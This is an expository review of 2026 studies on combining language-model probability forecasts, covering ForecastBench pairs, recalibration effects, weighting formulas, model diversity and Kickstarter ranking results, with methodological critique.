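Anyone who wants a probability for an event can now ask dozens of language models. The models differ in skill and often agree, so a user has to decide which forecasts to pool and how to weight them. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one outside the pool.

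### Data and method

The forecasts came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores language models' predictions about future events as the events resolve. Some questions have several yes/no parts, called subquestions. For example, a question about tomorrow's weather in two cities may ask whether it will rain in both and whether it will rain only in the first.

Peng and colleagues kept one version of each model and formed groups of models that had all answered at least 1,000 of the same subquestions. This produced 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models. They included 70 models in all, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers then did the following for each group:

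1. Split the shared subquestions at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Find the model with the lowest Brier score on the test half, and call it the benchmark.
3. Form every possible pair of the remaining models, which gives 1,121 pairs over the 16 groups.
4. Fit a combining rule to each pair on the training half, and compare its test score with the benchmark's.

Peng and colleagues fitted two rules by minimizing the Brier score. The linear rule's forecast is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, capped at 1. The log-odds rule is logistic stacking without an intercept. The coefficients can't be negative but don't have to sum to one. For comparison, they also tried several rules that need no fitting, including the simple average. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) with ten equal bins, without changing the benchmark or the coefficients.

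| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the benchmark | Pairs at least as good as both members | Pairs that matched or beat the benchmark's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear | 315 (28%) | 1,073 (96%) | 772 (69%) |
| Fitted log-odds | 84 (7%) | 1,022 (91%) | 291 (26%) |
| Simple average | 70 (6%) | 736 (66%) | 271 (24%) |

The fitted linear rule had a lower Brier score than the simple average for 949 of the pairs. Equal weights usually do better against fitted weights than they did here, a pattern known as the forecast combination puzzle. But each fit estimated only two coefficients from at least 500 outcomes.

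The 96 percent in the table is less impressive than it looks. The fitted rule could copy either member, so it can't do worse than either one on the training half. With so many outcomes, most of that advantage remains on the test half.

### Pooling or rescaling

Coefficients that don't have to sum to one also rescale the forecasts, which is a form of recalibration. In one group, the best linear pair combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large with coefficients of 0.45 and 0.23. If the two models forecast 0.9 and 0.8, this rule gives 0.59, whereas their simple average is 0.85. Because the coefficients sum to 0.68, the rule can never give a probability above that. The pair's Brier score was 0.152, against 0.180 for the benchmark, Claude 3 Opus.

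The fitted log-odds rule can't make this kind of correction. If both models give 0.5, their log odds are zero and the rule returns 0.5 whatever its coefficients, while the linear rule above returns 0.34. The linear rule therefore has an advantage when models give "yes" too much probability. In this group, it matched or beat the benchmark for 27 of 28 pairs, and the log-odds rule did so for two.

The published coefficients suggest that rescaling explains much of the linear rule's success elsewhere too. Peng and colleagues list the best pair in each group. They also repeated the analysis with groups that shared at least 4,000 subquestions and separately for finance and politics questions.

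| Comparison | Sum of coefficients, best linear pairs | Linear pairs that matched or beat the benchmark | Log-odds pairs that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (16 groups) | 0.66–1.06 | 28% | 7% |
| At least 4,000 shared subquestions (9 groups) | 0.66–0.79 | 67% | 15% |
| Finance (9 groups) | 0.54–0.82 | 82% | 11% |
| Politics (12 groups) | 0.81–1.00 | 22% | 17% |

The linear rule was far ahead where the coefficients summed to well below one, and only slightly ahead in politics, where most sums were close to 0.9. The main comparison shows a similar pattern. The best pair beat the benchmark in eight of the nine groups where its coefficients summed to 0.80 or less, but in only three of the other seven, where the sum was between 0.99 and 1.06.

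One of the finance results involves no pooling. The best linear "pair" gave one of its models a coefficient of zero, leaving only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's probability multiplied by 0.54. This scored 0.201, while the best unadjusted model scored 0.247.

To check whether recalibration alone could explain their results, Peng and colleagues corrected each weaker model separately with a logistic regression on its log odds. The best corrected model matched or beat the benchmark in 7 of the 16 groups, compared with 11 for the best linear pair, and matched or beat the best pair in only two. So combining two models probably adds something. However, there are many more pairs than single models to choose from, and the researchers did not recalibrate the benchmark. A cleaner test would rescale the benchmark too, or require the pair's coefficients to sum to one.

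Rescaling also accounts for most of the calibration result. The simple average matched the benchmark's ECE about as often as the fitted log-odds rule did, so neither averaging nor fitting was enough by itself. The benchmark was also easier to match on ECE than on Brier score, because Peng and colleagues had chosen it for its Brier score, not its calibration.

### Choosing pairs after the fact

The figure of 11 groups out of 16 depends on choosing the best pair by its test score. The largest group has 136 pairs, and a user would have to pick one before seeing the outcomes. The 28 percent success rate covers every pair, so it doesn't depend on this choice. If anything, it is a harsh measure, because the benchmark is the model that scored best on the test half, partly by luck.

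The 1,121 pairs are not independent tests either, because the same models and subquestions recur across groups. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet belongs to all nine groups in which the coefficients summed to 0.80 or less, and to no other group.

The split between training and test data is another weakness. Related subquestions can fall on opposite sides of it, even when the answer to one determines the answer to another. For example, if it rained in both cities, it can't have rained only in the first. Two coefficients can't memorize individual answers, but they can reflect how often "yes" was right in a set of related subquestions. A random split also allows the coefficients to be fitted to outcomes from after the forecasts they correct, which no real user could do. For the finance and politics comparisons, Peng and colleagues kept each question's subquestions together, so splitting up questions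 doesn't explain the linear rule's large advantage in finance, though the split may still have mixed earlier and later outcomes.

Larger pools brought little further improvement. At least one fitted linear pool of three models matched or beat the benchmark in 12 groups, compared with 11 groups for pools of four or five. Only two groups had a successful linear pair whose combined list price for input text was lower than the benchmark's.

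### When a weaker model helps

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) studied whether someone who already has a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model should also consult a less accurate language model. When the two weights sum to one, their formula for the best weight under the Brier score is Krüger's formula for two components. Let G be the amount by which the language model's average Brier score is worse, and A the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. The language model's weight is then 1/2 − G/(2A), which is positive only if G is less than A, and the improvement over the existing forecast alone is (A − G)²/(4A).

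Suppose the two Brier scores are 0.15 and 0.17, so G is 0.02. If the forecasts typically differ by 0.2, A is 0.04. The best weight for the weaker forecast is then 0.25, which improves the score by 0.0025 over using the better forecast alone. A simple average would only match the better forecast's score. If the forecasts typically differ by 0.14 or less, giving the weaker one any positive weight doesn't improve the score.

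A model that disagrees with the market does not necessarily improve the pool. A model that copied the market price and added random noise would disagree with the market, but the noise would raise G and A by the same amount, so the model's best weight would be zero.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea on 4,974 resolved questions with four language models, the largest of which had 120 billion parameters. The best model's Brier score was 25 percent worse than that of the recalibrated outside forecast. But pooling the outside forecast with all four models improved on the outside forecast by 3.35 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 1.8 to 4.9 percent.

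This is stronger evidence for pooling than the comparison of pairs. The weights summed to one, the researchers fitted them only to outcomes already known at the time of each forecast, and they recalibrated the outside forecast as well as the pool. They used a different kind of correction for each, but applying the pool's kind to the outside forecast improved it by only about 0.2 percent. However, the models answered after the events had happened, without access to search. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, which reduces the risk that a model had seen the answer but can't rule it out.

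The weights could be negative, and they varied with the source of the outside forecast. For a source with 50 past outcomes, the method took an equal average of the weights fitted to that source and the weights fitted to all sources. With more outcomes, it relied more on the source's own weights. More flexible methods did no better. The language models changed the forecast less when the market or crowd had more participants. Showing the models the outside forecast before they answered cut the possible improvement from 0.0015 to 0.0007, presumably because their answers moved toward it.

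### Similar skill, different errors

When models are about equally accurate, G is small and disagreement largely determines which ones are worth adding. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) examined such a case with 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The researchers gave the same search results to four general-purpose models and one they had trained for forecasting. They averaged five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model, and scored all 101 possible ways of dividing the five among the models.

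The best allocation took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The researchers then removed each model in turn and found the best allocation without it. The score is logarithmic, rescaled so that always forecasting 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

| Model removed | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | about 0.6 |
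| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other general-purpose models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could largely replace the other.

The researchers chose the allocation and measured the losses on the same 113 questions, and they gave no confidence intervals. By the large-sample approximation used earlier for stacking weights, adding even a useless model with a freely fitted weight would raise the score on those questions by roughly 0.6 points on average, or about half that if the weight can't be negative. Removing Grok 4 lowers the score by much more than this, but removing the specially trained model does not.

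### Learned rules for fifteen models

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used more flexible combining rules. He asked 15 language models, without internet access, to forecast questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. To combine their forecasts, he trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 160 questions, then tested both on 94 questions that resolved after every language model's training data ended.

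| Forecast | Brier score on 94 test questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Simple average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Both learned rules, the logistic regression and the neural network, beat all 15 individual models. But always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25, which is better than the neural network and every individual model. The logistic regression did better than this baseline, but its lead is too small to establish with 94 questions. The models were badly overconfident, and much of the benefit of learning probably came from making the forecasts less extreme.

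A much simpler formula supports the same conclusion. Douven retrained the neural network on more of the questions, then searched for short expressions that approximated it and found one that uses only two models. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's, treats the difference as log odds, and converts it to a probability. The result always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and it is 0.5 whenever the two models give the same probability. The formula scored 0.243 on the test questions, almost as well as the logistic regression on all 15 models.

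Douven offers a different explanation for the gains, that a model's contribution depends on how its errors relate to the other models' errors. Nine of the 15 weights in the logistic regression were negative, so the rule used some models as a contrast to others. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its accuracy. These results fit the explanation, but with only 15 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.52 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so neither correlation is significant.

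Some models had probably seen the answers to the training questions. The average of the five small models' forecasts had a Brier score 36 percent worse than the average of the ten larger models' forecasts on the main set of questions, but only 9 percent worse on the 94 test questions. Weights learned from the older questions may partly reflect how well models remember answers, which does not help them predict future events.

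A good outside forecast would have helped more than any of these rules. On the main set of 208 questions, the market price in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, had a Brier score of 0.132, compared with 0.266 for the average of the 15 models.

### When the best model wins

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), combining forecasters mostly made the forecasts worse. The task was to rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. Language models and people compared the projects two at a time, while three investors with business-school training ranked them directly. They all used the same summaries and made their forecasts before the outcomes were known.

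| Ranking | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and best investor | 0.67 |
| Top three models | about 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |

The last row is the only pair of forecasters that beat the best model, and its lead of 0.03 was not statistically significant.

These methods combine rankings, not probabilities, so the results for linear pools don't carry over directly. The three top models had correlations of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.71, but their combination did worse than each of them, which can't happen to a linear pool under the Brier score.

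A similar trade-off between skill and disagreement still applies. If two sets of standardized scores have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and r with each other, their sum has a correlation of (r₁ + r₂)/√(2(1 + r)) with the outcome. This formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only a rough guide for rankings. It implies that adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini 2.5 Pro's would help only if the two had a correlation below about 0.29. The investors' correlations with the top models ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.58. Adding the ranking from GPT-5 Mini, which was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, would help at any correlation below about 0.92.

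The gap in skill was thus too large for the investor's different view to make up for it, whereas Grok 4 was close enough to its rivals for its different errors to help. The weaker models that Tiwari and colleagues used were also far behind the outside forecast, but fitted weights limited their influence, while Csaszar and colleagues weighted all forecasters equally.

They also identified the best model only after the projects closed. When they repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' accuracy rankings had a correlation of only about 0.54 with those from the first test. Claude models do well on most common benchmarks but ranked near the bottom of the language models in the first test. Someone who had to choose a single model in advance could easily have done worse than the top-three combination.
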